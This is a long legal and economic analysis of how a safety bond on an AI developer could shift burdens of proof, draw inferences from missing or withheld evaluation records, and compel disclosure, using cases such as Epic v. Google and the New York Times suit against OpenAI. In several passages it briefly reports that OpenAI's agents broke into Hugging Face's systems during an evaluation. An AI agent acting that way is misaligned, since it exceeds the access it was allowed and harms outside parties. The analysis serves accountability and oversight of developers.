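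*Cadman* (2006) limited when the burden shifts. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, an employer generally doesn't have to justify paying more for longer service, because experience usually helps people do their jobs better. Lexnet's *Jurisprudence of the European Union* describes this as refining *Danfoss* so that the burden moves only if the worker can substantiate that discrimination is likely. If a developer uses an agreed outside evaluator, a bond could similarly require the claimant to cast specific doubt on the evaluator's work before the burden moves.

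### A German duty to explain, and two European directives

German courts sometimes require a defendant to describe its internal affairs without making it prove anything. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. A buyer suing for intentional harm had to show that someone in the company's leadership was responsible for the software or knew about it, but he had no way to find out. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Volkswagen had to state who had approved the software and what its board knew. Volkswagen didn't give an adequate account, so the court treated the buyer's allegation as admitted. If the company had given a specific account, the buyer would have had to disprove it.

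The buyer needed some basis for his allegation. His was good because the software was already public knowledge and a fraud affecting millions of cars was unlikely to have happened without the leadership. A similar duty would suit questions such as who approved early use of a model, where the answer is more in people's memories than in logs. The developer's account would also commit it to names and dates that a claimant could check. But a sufficiently detailed account would return the burden to the claimant even if it were false.

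The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under Article 9, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially for technical reasons. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

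The directive wouldn't help the claimant on the bond. It provides compensation for injury and for damage to property or data caused by defective products, but a developer can break a testing promise without hurting anyone. The presumption that applies after an obvious malfunction also does little to help an adjudicator determine when the tests ran.

The AI Liability Directive would have come closer. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and, as Kierans and colleagues mention, abandoned it in early 2025. It covered claims based on fault. If a company ignored a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The Product Liability Directive has no presumption about conduct. The proposal would also have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and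 what its AI system did. Companies could have rebutted both presumptions, and a claimant still had to have suffered damage.

### Presuming that a model has an unlawful ancestor

AI developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones. If the older model learned from pirated books, the new one may benefit from them without ever having processed them, and comparing its output with the books may not reveal this. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a presumption for such cases. A court must first have ruled that the training of the older model infringed copyright. The claimant must then make an initial showing that the newer model is "principally derived" from it, for example because the developer started from the older model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or trained largely on its output. The court would then presume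 that the newer model is tainted too.

The developer could rebut this by showing an independent training history, with records such as fingerprinted lists of its datasets. It could also show that it had removed the taint by retraining from scratch on clean data or by using a verified unlearning method. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the developer should have to persuade the court, not just produce evidence. Their reason is again access to the records, since a claimant could hardly prove that no clean source existed.

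Rule 301 doesn't let an ordinary presumption shift the burden of persuasion, so Mukherjee and Chang would have courts treat the developer's answers as affirmative defenses, and they cite section 295 as a precedent. This is the weakest step in their argument. Rule 301 makes an exception for presumptions that Congress has strengthened by statute, but Congress hasn't done so for training data. Mukherjee and Chang also don't address the expectation that section 295 would not apply where ordinary discovery is enough.

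They respond to the concern that the rule would discourage innovation by arguing that the trigger is narrow, that record-keeping will get cheaper, and that licensed music services grew up after courts ruled against the file-sharing service Napster. The Napster example shows that an industry can replace an unlawful input, but not what effect a presumption would have. They also concede that large companies could absorb the costs more easily, but think targeted fixes and standard certificates for clean data would help small ones.

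The trigger may be too narrow to matter much because it requires a court ruling against the older model, and big copyright cases often settle. Anthropic's settled for a proposed $1.5 billion after the court declined to rule before trial that keeping pirated books was fair use. A settlement gives the next claimant no final judgment to rely on. A bond could avoid this problem by using triggers that don't require a court ruling.

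### Four candidate triggers for the invented bond

A good trigger for shifting the burden is a fact that outsiders can observe and that is much more common among developers in breach than among compliant ones. The table uses invented rates for four candidates. Before considering these facts, we assume that one in five accused developers is in breach.

| Trigger | Trips if in breach | Trips if compliant | Chance of breach after it trips |
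|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation report by the due date | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Repeated outside test contradicts the reported result | 20% | 2% | 71% |
| Serious incident | 6% | 3% | 33% |
| Refused audit | 30% | 2% | 79% |

These rates are guesses, since there is no history of such bonds. They would also change once developers knew the triggers, because a developer in breach would take more care to file its reports on time.

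Outsiders don't know when internal use of a model begins, so if a report's deadline is counted from that day, they could fail to notice that it is missing. The bond should require a quarterly report on each model in internal use, giving the date of first use, the version tested and the dates of the named evaluations. A compliant developer with a 5% chance of missing each deadline would miss at least one in about 19% of years. This is tolerable if the developer can clear itself by producing dated transcripts within 30 days, at a cost of $100,000. The bond should require the transcripts because, under a rule like Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a manager's sworn statement might be enough to defeat the presumption of breach.

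The parties could also make late filing a separate breach with a small fixed forfeiture. According to the North Dakota commentary, a conclusive presumption, which nobody may rebut, is really a rule of substantive law. If a late report forfeited the whole $500 million bond with no chance to rebut, the bond would in effect secure timely paperwork rather than the safety commitment.

Outside tests can't help when the developer uses the model only internally, because outsiders can't reach it. Even if the model has been released, outsiders may be testing a later version, or they may be better or worse than the developer at drawing out an ability. False contradictions also become more likely as more groups run tests. If 20 groups each test a compliant developer's model and each has a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting the reported result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Counting a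 contradiction only when the same group finds it again in a fresh test lowers that chance to about 5%. This assumes the errors are independent, but a group that reuses a faulty prompt will probably repeat its mistake.

A confirmed contradiction should require the developer to produce its original transcripts and identify the version it tested. If the transcripts show that the developer ran the named tests properly on the final model and that the outsiders found a better way to elicit the ability, the developer has kept its promise to test. It may still have to pause if the bond counts outside results toward the threshold.

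Serious incidents are often visible, but outsiders may not know who caused them, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's agents broke in. An incident is also weak evidence that a developer broke a promise to test, because evaluations don't catch every danger. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so if anything it suggests that OpenAI was testing.

The notes to Rule 301 describe two railroad cases about when an accident can justify a presumption of negligence. In 1910, in a case about a derailment, the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a train injured someone. In 1929, in a case about a collision at a crossing, it struck down a Georgia presumption because there was no rational connection between the mere fact of a collision and anyone's negligence. The committee found the two decisions hard to reconcile, and the Georgia presumption was also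 stronger, since the railroad had to prove that it had taken care. A bond is a contract and doesn't have to pass a constitutional test, but its drafters could still ask whether a fact is rationally connected to a breach before letting it shift the burden. An incident resembles the crossing collision more than the derailment, so it should only require the developer to produce its test dates. If it also shifted the burden of persuasion, developers would have a strong reason to conceal incidents.

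A refused audit is the easiest trigger to establish, because the auditor knows it has been turned away. Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive contains a similar presumption against a company that fails to disclose evidence. A compliant developer might still refuse for a good reason, for instance because the auditor works for a rival or wants files unrelated to the bond. If the bond names acceptable auditors and lists the records they can inspect, the developer should have few good reasons to refuse. It could then rebut the presumption by showing that the request went beyond the list, or by giving the same records to a neutral expert within a short deadline. An adjudicator might draw an inference from a refusal even if the bond has no clause shifting the burden, but with the clause the developer knows the consequence in advance.

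A refused audit is the only trigger in the table that exceeds 75% by itself, so it is the best candidate for shifting the burden of persuasion. The other three should shift only the burden of production. A production burden does little harm to a compliant developer that can find its files, but putting the burden of persuasion on the wrong developer could cost it $500 million.

### When the trigger is itself a secret

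A presumption doesn't help a claimant who needs the developer's files to trigger it. "Internal use before the evaluations" would be useless as a basic fact because it is the breach itself. The second step of Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is weak because an outsider will rarely know how much of a model's training data came from an older model. They hope the training-data summaries required by the EU's AI Act will help, but they also rely on courts ordering disclosure, which returns the claimant to the problem the presumption was supposed to solve. Section 295 works best when the claimant can find evidence in the product itself.

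The AI Act's presumption also starts from a fact that only the developer knows, since outsiders can only estimate how much computation it used. The Act therefore requires the developer to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold. A bond can likewise impose a reporting duty. Until the parties agree to quarterly reports and audits, outsiders can't tell from a developer's silence whether it ran the tests or skipped them. After that, anyone can establish that a report is missing or undated. Under such a clause, the undated safety report in the invented case would have counted as no report, and the developer would have had to produce the transcripts that prove the breach.

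A developer that files on time but lies about the date would avoid this trigger. It could also leave a secret model off the list or give the auditor altered files. Visible triggers will therefore catch careless developers more often than dishonest ones. But they force a dishonest developer to make a specific false statement, which a log or a former employee might later contradict.

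## What may be concluded from records that are missing or withheld?

Suppose the invented bond has no clause about late reports or refused audits, and the claimant asks for the evaluation transcripts. The developer refuses, or replies that it no longer has them. The adjudicator can still draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that evidence a party controls but fails to produce would have hurt that party's case. The inference is usually optional, so the adjudicator has to decide how much weight to give the failure to produce the transcripts.

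### Why silence can give a developer away

The economists Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost. Buyers who assume the worst about anything such a seller leaves out will usually be right.

The same reasoning applies to accused developers. Suppose each developer's record would earn a score from 1 to 10, and all the scores are equally common. The adjudicator gives a silent developer the average score of all those that stay silent. If every developer stayed silent, that average would be 5.5, so any developer with a 6 or better would produce its record. The remaining scores, 1 to 5, average 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 produce theirs too. The average then drops to 2, so the 3s come forward, followed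 by the 2s. That leaves only developers with a 1, who gain nothing by producing their records.

For this to work, the developer must have a record, the adjudicator must know that it has one, and the record must cost nothing to hand over and be impossible to fake. The adjudicator must also be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and tended to withhold it when it was less favorable. The other players weren't skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback, which an arbitrator who hears only one safety-bond case in a career won't get.

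### Lost records and costly ones

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that everyone knows the information exists. In Dye's model, company managers sometimes have news for investors and sometimes don't. Investors can't tell a manager with no news from one who is hiding bad news, so some bad news stays hidden.

In the scoring example, suppose that one developer in ten has innocently lost its record, and that good and bad records are equally likely to go missing. The silent group now includes some developers with good scores, so its average is about 2.9, and developers with a 1 or a 2 gain by withholding their records. If half of all developers have lost their records, the average is about 4.6, and everyone with a 4 or below stays silent. The bond's promise to keep transcripts for five years therefore supports its other promises, because the more reliably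 developers keep their records, the more an adjudicator can conclude when one is missing.

Disclosing a record can also do harm. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that when disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors, managers withhold moderately good news as well as bad. Evaluation transcripts can be harmful to disclose because they contain answers about pathogens and information useful to rivals. Developers black out parts of outside assessors' reports for similar reasons.

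Some software owners routinely resist disclosure. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program. If a company would fight every request regardless of what its files contained, its refusal of a request is not evidence of what is in them.

### What a refusal is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much withholding records raises the probability of breach. Suppose again that one in five accused developers is in breach, and that developers withhold their transcripts 70% of the time when in breach and 10% of the time when compliant. Of 100 accused developers, 14 of the 20 in breach would withhold, as would 8 of the 80 compliant ones. So 14 of the 22 developers that withhold are in breach, and withholding raises the probability of breach from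 20% to about 64%.

If compliant developers withhold records 40% of the time, 32 of the 80 do so. The chance that a developer who withholds has committed a breach is then 14 in 46, or about 30%. The adjudicator assumes the same withholding rate for guilty developers in both cases, so the result depends on how often compliant developers withhold, which nobody has measured for AI developers. Withholding alone would make a breach more likely than not only if compliant developers withheld less than 17.5% of the time. It would meet the 75% working figure for clear and convincing evidence only if they withheld less than about 6% of the time.

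Most claimants will have other evidence besides a refusal. In the invented case, the talk about early March and the date on which training ended together doubled the odds of a breach. If the adjudicator adds the refusal, the chance of a breach rises to 78% when compliant developers withhold records 10% of the time, and the claimant would meet even the higher standard. When compliant developers withhold records 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 47%, and the claimant would narrowly lose under the ordinary standard. The calculation treats the refusal and the other evidence as independent, which may not be quite right, since a developer embarrassed by a talk may refuse access to its records whether or not it is in breach.

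The adjudicator can learn more from a refusal if it first removes the innocent reasons for refusing. It could offer to have a neutral expert read the transcripts in confidence and report only the dates and version numbers. If compliant developers then refuse 2% of the time and developers in breach 50%, a refusal raises the chance of breach from 20% to 86%. A narrower request also helps, because a company has many legitimate reasons to refuse "all safety records" and very few to refuse the timestamps on one set of evaluations.

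### What courts infer from lost evidence

Courts have long drawn inferences against a party that withholds evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the boy got back an empty socket. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should presume the strongest case against him and award the value of the best jewels that would fit the socket.

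The boy had already shown that the shop took his stones, so the inference settled only their value. Inferring a breach from a missing file goes further. A closer parallel would be a developer that admits it used a model above the danger threshold but has deleted the transcripts showing how far above. If the developer forfeits bond money in proportion to the breach, the adjudicator could assume that the model was far above the threshold.

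In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court must find that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information before it can presume that the information was unfavorable, instruct the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the other side's favor.

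Before this version of the rule took effect in December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits as having held that it could be, along with the D.C. Circuit in at least one circumstance. The rule didn't change the law on physical evidence. So in a court that still accepts negligence for physical evidence, a developer could face an adverse inference for carelessly losing an engineer's paper notebook but not for carelessly losing server logs.

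The committee that drafted the rule explained the change in a note quoted by the legal software company Logikcull. A party that destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit probably thought the evidence was bad for its case. Negligence, even gross negligence, "does not logically support that inference". In Bayesian terms, a careless company loses good and bad records at the same rate, so the loss doesn't change the odds that the missing records were bad.

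That is mostly right, but a company that is careless with its records may be careless with its tests too. If developers in breach lose their transcripts through carelessness 30% of the time and compliant ones 20% of the time, such a loss raises a 20% chance of breach to about 27%. This is some evidence of breach, but much too little to justify taking $500 million from the developer.

The Second Circuit applied the rule in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). Hoffer had sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for excessive force, and a video of one of them tasing him was missing. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could hold the missing video against the officers, and they won. The appeals court held that the party asking for the sanction must prove intent to deprive by a preponderance of the evidence. According to eDiscovery Today's *Culpable State of Mind* (2025), it added that acting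 "knowingly" is not enough. Cahill's *Second Circuit Says Specific Intent Is Required to Impose Sanctions for Spoliation* (2025), a law firm's note, describes a consensus emerging across the circuits. But *Amended Rule 37(e)*, also in *Judicature*, counted more than 60 decisions that ignored the rule, often without explanation.

The rule wouldn't address much of what could go wrong with the bond, because it covers evidence for a lawsuit that someone expects. According to the drafting committee's note, a separate obligation to keep information doesn't necessarily create a duty to preserve it for the lawsuit, so the bond's five-year promise wouldn't trigger the rule by itself. If the developer deletes its transcripts a year before anyone complains, the claimant can allege a breach of the promise to keep them but probably can't get the inference about what they contained. OpenAI's engineers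 wiped the agents' message board unintentionally while repairing a server, so the inference would be unavailable even if a lawsuit had been expected.

### Withholding evidence from an arbitrator or an international court

Rule 37(e) covers only information that a party has lost. If a party still has the records and disobeys an order to produce them, another part of Rule 37 allows the court to treat the disputed facts as established, even without proof of intent.

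Arbitrators have a similar power if they follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which are widely used in international cases. Under Article 9 of the 2020 version, a tribunal may infer that a document would be adverse to a party that fails, without satisfactory explanation, to produce it. The tribunal must have ordered the party to produce the document, or the party must have failed to object in time when the other side requested it. A parallel provision covers other evidence, such as testimony. Because the claimant doesn't have to prove intent, these rules are more favorable than Rule 37(e) to a claimant on the bond.

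The rules don't tell the tribunal when it should use this power. Sharpe's *Drawing Adverse Inferences from the Non-production of Evidence* (2006) collected conditions from earlier decisions. The party asking for the inference should offer all its corroborating evidence, including enough to make an initial case. The other side must have access to the missing evidence and know that it has to produce it, and the inference must fit the rest of the record. Like the arithmetic above, these conditions give a refusal more weight when other evidence already points the same way. A claimant with the conference talk could meet them, but suspicion alone would not be enough.

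In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice decided a case in which the accused state controlled access to the evidence. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The Court held that Albania's exclusive control over its territory did not shift the burden of proof. But that control made direct proof hard to get, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

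Britain had withheld evidence as well. It refused, on grounds of secrecy, to produce its naval orders for the passage in which the destroyers struck the mines, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from this refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed. The ships had acted in plain view, so the Court had evidence other than the orders. A developer that withholds records on security grounds might hope for the same treatment, but nobody outside the developer can watch it run its evaluations.

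### Google's deleted chats

Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google is an instructive recent case. *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025), the appeals court's opinion, recounts that Epic, the maker of Fortnite, sued in August 2020 after Google removed the game from its app store. Google then had a duty to keep relevant evidence, but its employees used an internal messaging system, Google Chat, that deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. Google left that choice to individual employees, including those it had told to preserve evidence.

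Google argued that it had done enough. *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Edelman's collection of the filings, quotes Google's position that the rule "does not call for perfection". The company also said that the plaintiffs had suffered no harm, since they had Google's contracts, emails, presentations and transaction data and hadn't explained why the chats would contain anything unique. In *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*, a Google spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had produced over 3 million documents, including thousands of chats.

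After a hearing on the chats, Judge James Donato ruled against Google in March 2023. He ordered it to pay legal costs and postponed deciding on any further sanction, adding that he wouldn't decide the antitrust case itself "on the basis of lost Chat communications". In the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order for Epic and Match Trial* (October 2023), he described Google's failure to preserve the chats as intentional and harmful to the plaintiffs. He chose a permissive inference, under which the jury could hold the deletions against Google but didn't have to, and called this a "reasonable and proportionate remedy". Epic could question witnesses about their chats but couldn't mention the instruction on this inference in its opening statement.

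The order allowed the instruction to name up to eight subjects on which the plaintiffs said they had lost evidence, depending on what came out at trial. One was Project Hug, under which Google made deals with leading game developers to keep their games off rival Android app stores. The Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) named none of the eight. The two-sentence instruction reminded the jurors that they had seen evidence of deliberate deletion and allowed them to infer that the deleted messages "contained evidence that would have been unfavorable to Google in this case".

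The judge's criticism had grown harsher during the trial. In *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends*, Albarazi (2023) reported the judge's concern that Google's destruction of evidence and its "bogus" claims of legal privilege amounted to a "frontal assault on the administration of justice". In a 2024 order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the judge cited trial testimony that it was widely understood inside the company that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation.

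The jury found unanimously for Epic on December 11, 2023, after 15 days of evidence from 45 witnesses. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in July 2025, and the chats don't appear in the court staff's summary of the issues on appeal.

Nobody can say how much the inference contributed to the verdict, because jurors don't give reasons and they also had the contracts and the testimony. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, declined to sanction it for the same deletions because sanctions wouldn't have changed his view of its liability. Plaintiffs elsewhere still want such an inference. Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, describes a May 2025 letter in which plaintiffs in a New York federal case asked permission to seek one.

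The timing is discouraging for a claimant on the bond. Epic sued in August 2020 and got its ruling on the chats more than two and a half years later, after extensive access to Google's files. Proving intent requires evidence about people's motives, which the defendant also holds. The plaintiffs in New York are relying partly on surviving messages in which employees discuss what to say where. If Google's staff had been more discreet, Epic would have had a harder time showing that the deletions were more than a bad default setting. A developer that deletes its transcripts on a 90-day schedule and leaves no messages about why might well escape the inference.

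### Records that can only hurt

Companies can respond to the use of their records in court by keeping fewer of them. Streitfeld reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that in 2008, when Google was under antitrust scrutiny, it warned employees to be careful about what they wrote and stopped saving their instant messages by default. If an adjudicator can punish a company only over records that exist or once existed, the company is safer not creating them.

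An AI developer can make fewer records in many ways. It can configure its testing software to save final scores but not transcripts, or discuss awkward decisions by phone. It could also run fewer tests. Researchers often find unexpected abilities through tests that no policy requires, and a lawyer who expects a claimant to read every transcript might advise against running them.

Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) models how disclosure rules affect a seller's decision to test the quality of its product when buyers can't see whether it has done so. If the law doesn't require disclosure, buyers suspect that a seller claiming ignorance tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller tests and publishes. If the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know, buyers have reason to believe a seller who claims ignorance, and the seller may choose not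 to test.

In this model, then, developers test more when silence is treated as suspicious, and may test less when they have a duty to disclose results but no duty to test. The invented bond already avoids the worst of this because it names the evaluations that the developer has to run, so not having those results is itself a breach. Missing records of other tests could still be held against the developer, unless the bond limited adverse inferences to the named evaluations and the logs needed to date them. A developer could then keep rough notes on an exploratory test, or delete them, without the adjudicator drawing any conclusion from that. But it could also run a revealing test without officially recording it and call it exploratory.

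The other gap is deletion before any dispute. Sanchirico's *Evidence Tampering* (2004) describes American law as regulating tampering much more strictly the closer it comes to trial. A developer makes most of the relevant decisions, such as what its software logs and how long the logs are kept, months before anyone thinks of suing.

The usual answer to missing records is a duty to create and keep specified records, with a penalty for breaking it whether or not anyone can prove what the records contained. The penalty is hard to set. Suppose a developer that broke its safety commitment has a 90% chance of losing a $500 million claim if it keeps its transcripts and a 20% chance if it deletes them. Deletion cuts its expected loss from $450 million to $100 million. A separate penalty would have to exceed $350 million to make deletion the more expensive choice, even if the claimant always noticed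 the deletion. But a penalty that size would be far too harsh for an honest developer whose storage failed.

The clause suggested earlier, which treats a named evaluation as skipped unless the developer produces its transcript, does this with only a small separate penalty, because a developer in breach gains nothing by deleting the transcript. An honest developer that lost its transcripts would also be treated as having skipped the evaluation, so the bond's terms should allow other proof that the tests ran, such as the cloud provider's computing records or an outside evaluator's working files. Without that allowance, a 1% yearly chance of losing the files would cost an honest developer an expected $5 million a year, although keeping a second copy elsewhere would remove most of that risk for very little money.

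### What developers now have to keep

Public law supplies only part of such a duty. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Besides the five-year rule for incident records, its safety chapter has signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after they place the model on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. But this description can't replace transcripts, and the developer writes it knowing that the AI Office may read it. The 10 years also run from the model's release, so the rule doesn't fit a model used only internally. According to Kodama and Chen, enforcement starts in August 2026, and companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the AI Act.

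California's SB 53 is narrower. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no general requirement to keep evaluation transcripts or training logs. A large developer that promises in its framework to retain its transcripts risks a fine of up to $1 million for deleting them, but deletion might save the developer $350 million in the invented case. A developer can also avoid that risk by leaving retention out of its framework.

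The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and to keep that information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Amendments then rewrote the Act along Californian lines before its start date of January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe the amended version as quite similar to SB 53, apart from faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. They don't list a stronger duty to keep test records among the differences.

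A legal duty to keep logs can also conflict with other obligations. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit, for example, OpenAI has cited its users' privacy in disputes over chat logs. Evaluation transcripts raise less of a privacy problem because the prompts usually come from a tester or a program, so the developer's main risk in keeping them for five years is that others may eventually read them.

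The parties to a bond therefore have to write most of the duty themselves. The phrase "full transcripts" in the invented bond leaves unclear whether it includes the model's intermediate reasoning, failed runs, or the testers' settings. A developer could save every answer from its model and still leave out the version number, which the claimant in the invented case needs most. A short list of required fields would be better, with the model version and start time first, and the developer should have to record them when the test runs.

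## How can a developer be made to hand over its records?

A developer that has kept every transcript can still refuse to show them. An adjudicator might hold the refusal against the developer, but the timestamps would help the claimant in the invented case much more. The claimant could get them through an inspection clause in the bond, an arbitrator's order or discovery in a lawsuit. A regulator could also demand them for its own purposes.

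| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection clause | Whoever the bond names | The records the bond lists, even before a dispute | Whatever the bond sets, such as a presumption of breach |
| Arbitrator's order | Either party to the arbitration | Relevant documents the other party holds, and little from anyone else | Usually an adverse inference or an order to pay costs |
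| Court discovery | Either party to a lawsuit that gets past the opening stage | Relevant files at a proportionate cost, including other companies' files | Fines, contempt, or loss of the disputed point or the whole case |
| Regulator's demand | The regulator | Whatever its statute covers | In the EU, a fine; in California, a court order and then contempt |

### Inspection rights in the bond

In an inspection clause, the developer agrees in advance that a named inspector may see certain records. The inspector can then examine them before anyone suspects a breach, without having to justify each request. For example, the US government's standard audit clause for negotiated contracts lets officials examine a contractor's records until three years after the final payment, and the contractor must put a similar clause into its larger subcontracts.

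The subcontract rule is worth copying. A cloud company may hold the login records that show when staff first used a model, and an outside evaluator may hold its own copy of the transcripts, but neither signed the bond. The developer can promise to get their written consent for the inspector to approach them directly.

Routine inspections also make it easier to request records, because a request doesn't imply an accusation. Suppose a developer uses four models internally and an inspector picks one at random each quarter. If the developer skipped the evaluations on one model, the inspector has a 25% chance of picking it in any quarter and about a 68% chance of picking it at least once in a year.

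The clause helps only the people it names. Hugging Face couldn't have used a bond between OpenAI and an insurer to find out whose agents had broken in. An inspector also can't force its way into a developer's systems. If the developer refuses access, the inspector has to rely on whatever consequence the bond sets for refusal, and on an adjudicator to enforce it.

### What an arbitrator can order

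If the bond sends disputes to arbitration, each side can ask the arbitrator to order the other to produce documents. Under the International Bar Association's evidence rules, a party must describe a particular document or a "narrow and specific" category of documents, and explain why they matter to the outcome and why it thinks the other side has them. The claimant on the bond could meet these requirements without any evidence of a breach, because the bond requires the developer to have the transcripts.

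An arbitrator has much less power over outsiders than over the parties. Under section 7 of the Federal Arbitration Act, arbitrators in the United States can summon outsiders to appear as witnesses and bring documents, and a federal court can enforce the summons. Appeals courts disagree about whether arbitrators can also make outsiders hand over documents before the hearing. The Eighth Circuit allowed this in 2000, but the Second, Third, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have since limited section 7 to documents that a witness brings to a hearing. An arbitrator can call a short hearing just to receive the documents, as the Second Circuit accepted in 2005.

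American courts give even less help to arbitration abroad. A federal statute lets them order people to hand over evidence for use in foreign tribunals, but the Supreme Court held in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022) that it doesn't cover private commercial arbitration. If the parties agreed to arbitrate in London, the claimant couldn't use that statute to get logs from a cloud company in Virginia. The claimant wouldn't need the statute if the cloud company had agreed in writing to hand over the logs.

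### Court discovery and the circle around it

Discovery in court reaches further. In an American federal case, each side can demand any relevant, unprivileged material if the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. Each side can also subpoena companies that aren't parties, although Cen and colleagues note that these companies get stronger protection. But the claimant first needs a complaint that the court won't dismiss, and then faces the Catch-22 described earlier, in which it has to justify access with evidence that only access would provide.

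The cases over TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, show how hard it can be to justify a request for records without having seen them. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused a criminal defendant access to the program's source code, partly because the defense expert's own declaration showed that she understood the program's method, which patents and articles also described. The defense had to show such knowledge to support its request, but the court treated it as a reason to refuse.

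New Jersey's appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defense could point to a similar program, FST. Auditors who read FST's code found that it left out some of the genetic data. Nobody could have seen this omission from the documentation, and it was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in another case. The *Pickett* court was also unimpressed by the published studies of TrueAllele's accuracy, since the program's developer had written six of the seven.

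Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure of the source code in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings where the parties disputed it. This probably overstates how often courts would refuse a claimant on the bond, because all 24 proceedings concern one product and judges tend to follow one another's rulings. Source code is also a much bigger request than a list of dates. But a developer could use the arguments that worked in those proceedings, replying that its safety report already describes how it tests or that its staff have published a paper on the method. Neither document would show when the tests ran.

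The developer's promise gives the claimant an advantage. Patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used an algorithm to cut off their care after hospital treatment. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guided physicians, but its policies had promised that physicians would make these decisions, so the claim for breach of contract could proceed. The visa applicant in *Mehrara v. Canada* had no comparable promise to rely on, and didn't get the officers' working notes because the court considered the software a mere organizing tool.

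### The New York Times' fight over OpenAI's data

In the newspapers' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which the *New York Times* filed in December 2023, OpenAI at first refused during discovery to describe its model in detail, citing commercial grounds. When the newspapers' lawyers later searched the training data on OpenAI's virtual machines, they had to do the technical work themselves, although OpenAI knew the system far better.

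After the lawyers lost their saved results, the *Times* argued that OpenAI was better placed to find the articles. The newspapers then asked the company to admit or deny facts about the copying, and OpenAI objected that this amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests. According to Cen and colleagues, the two sides have since agreed that the newspapers will supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI will search its data for them. These searches will miss paraphrases, as well as articles that another site republished without the original address and with enough changes to the wording.

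A similar division of work would suit the bond, with the claimant supplying the model's name and a date range and the developer running the search. This search would miss fewer records than a search for copied text, unless the developer recorded the model under another name.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show it reproducing their articles for users. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep the logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect users. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI has used people's chats as training data. This weakens the company's claim to be protecting its users, though they may well object more to a newspaper's lawyers reading their chats than to a company training on them.

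OpenAI lost this argument in December 2025, when a magistrate judge refused to reconsider her order that it hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The newspapers had sued almost two years earlier. The claimant on the bond would need far fewer files, but a developer with $500 million at stake could draw out the process in the same way.

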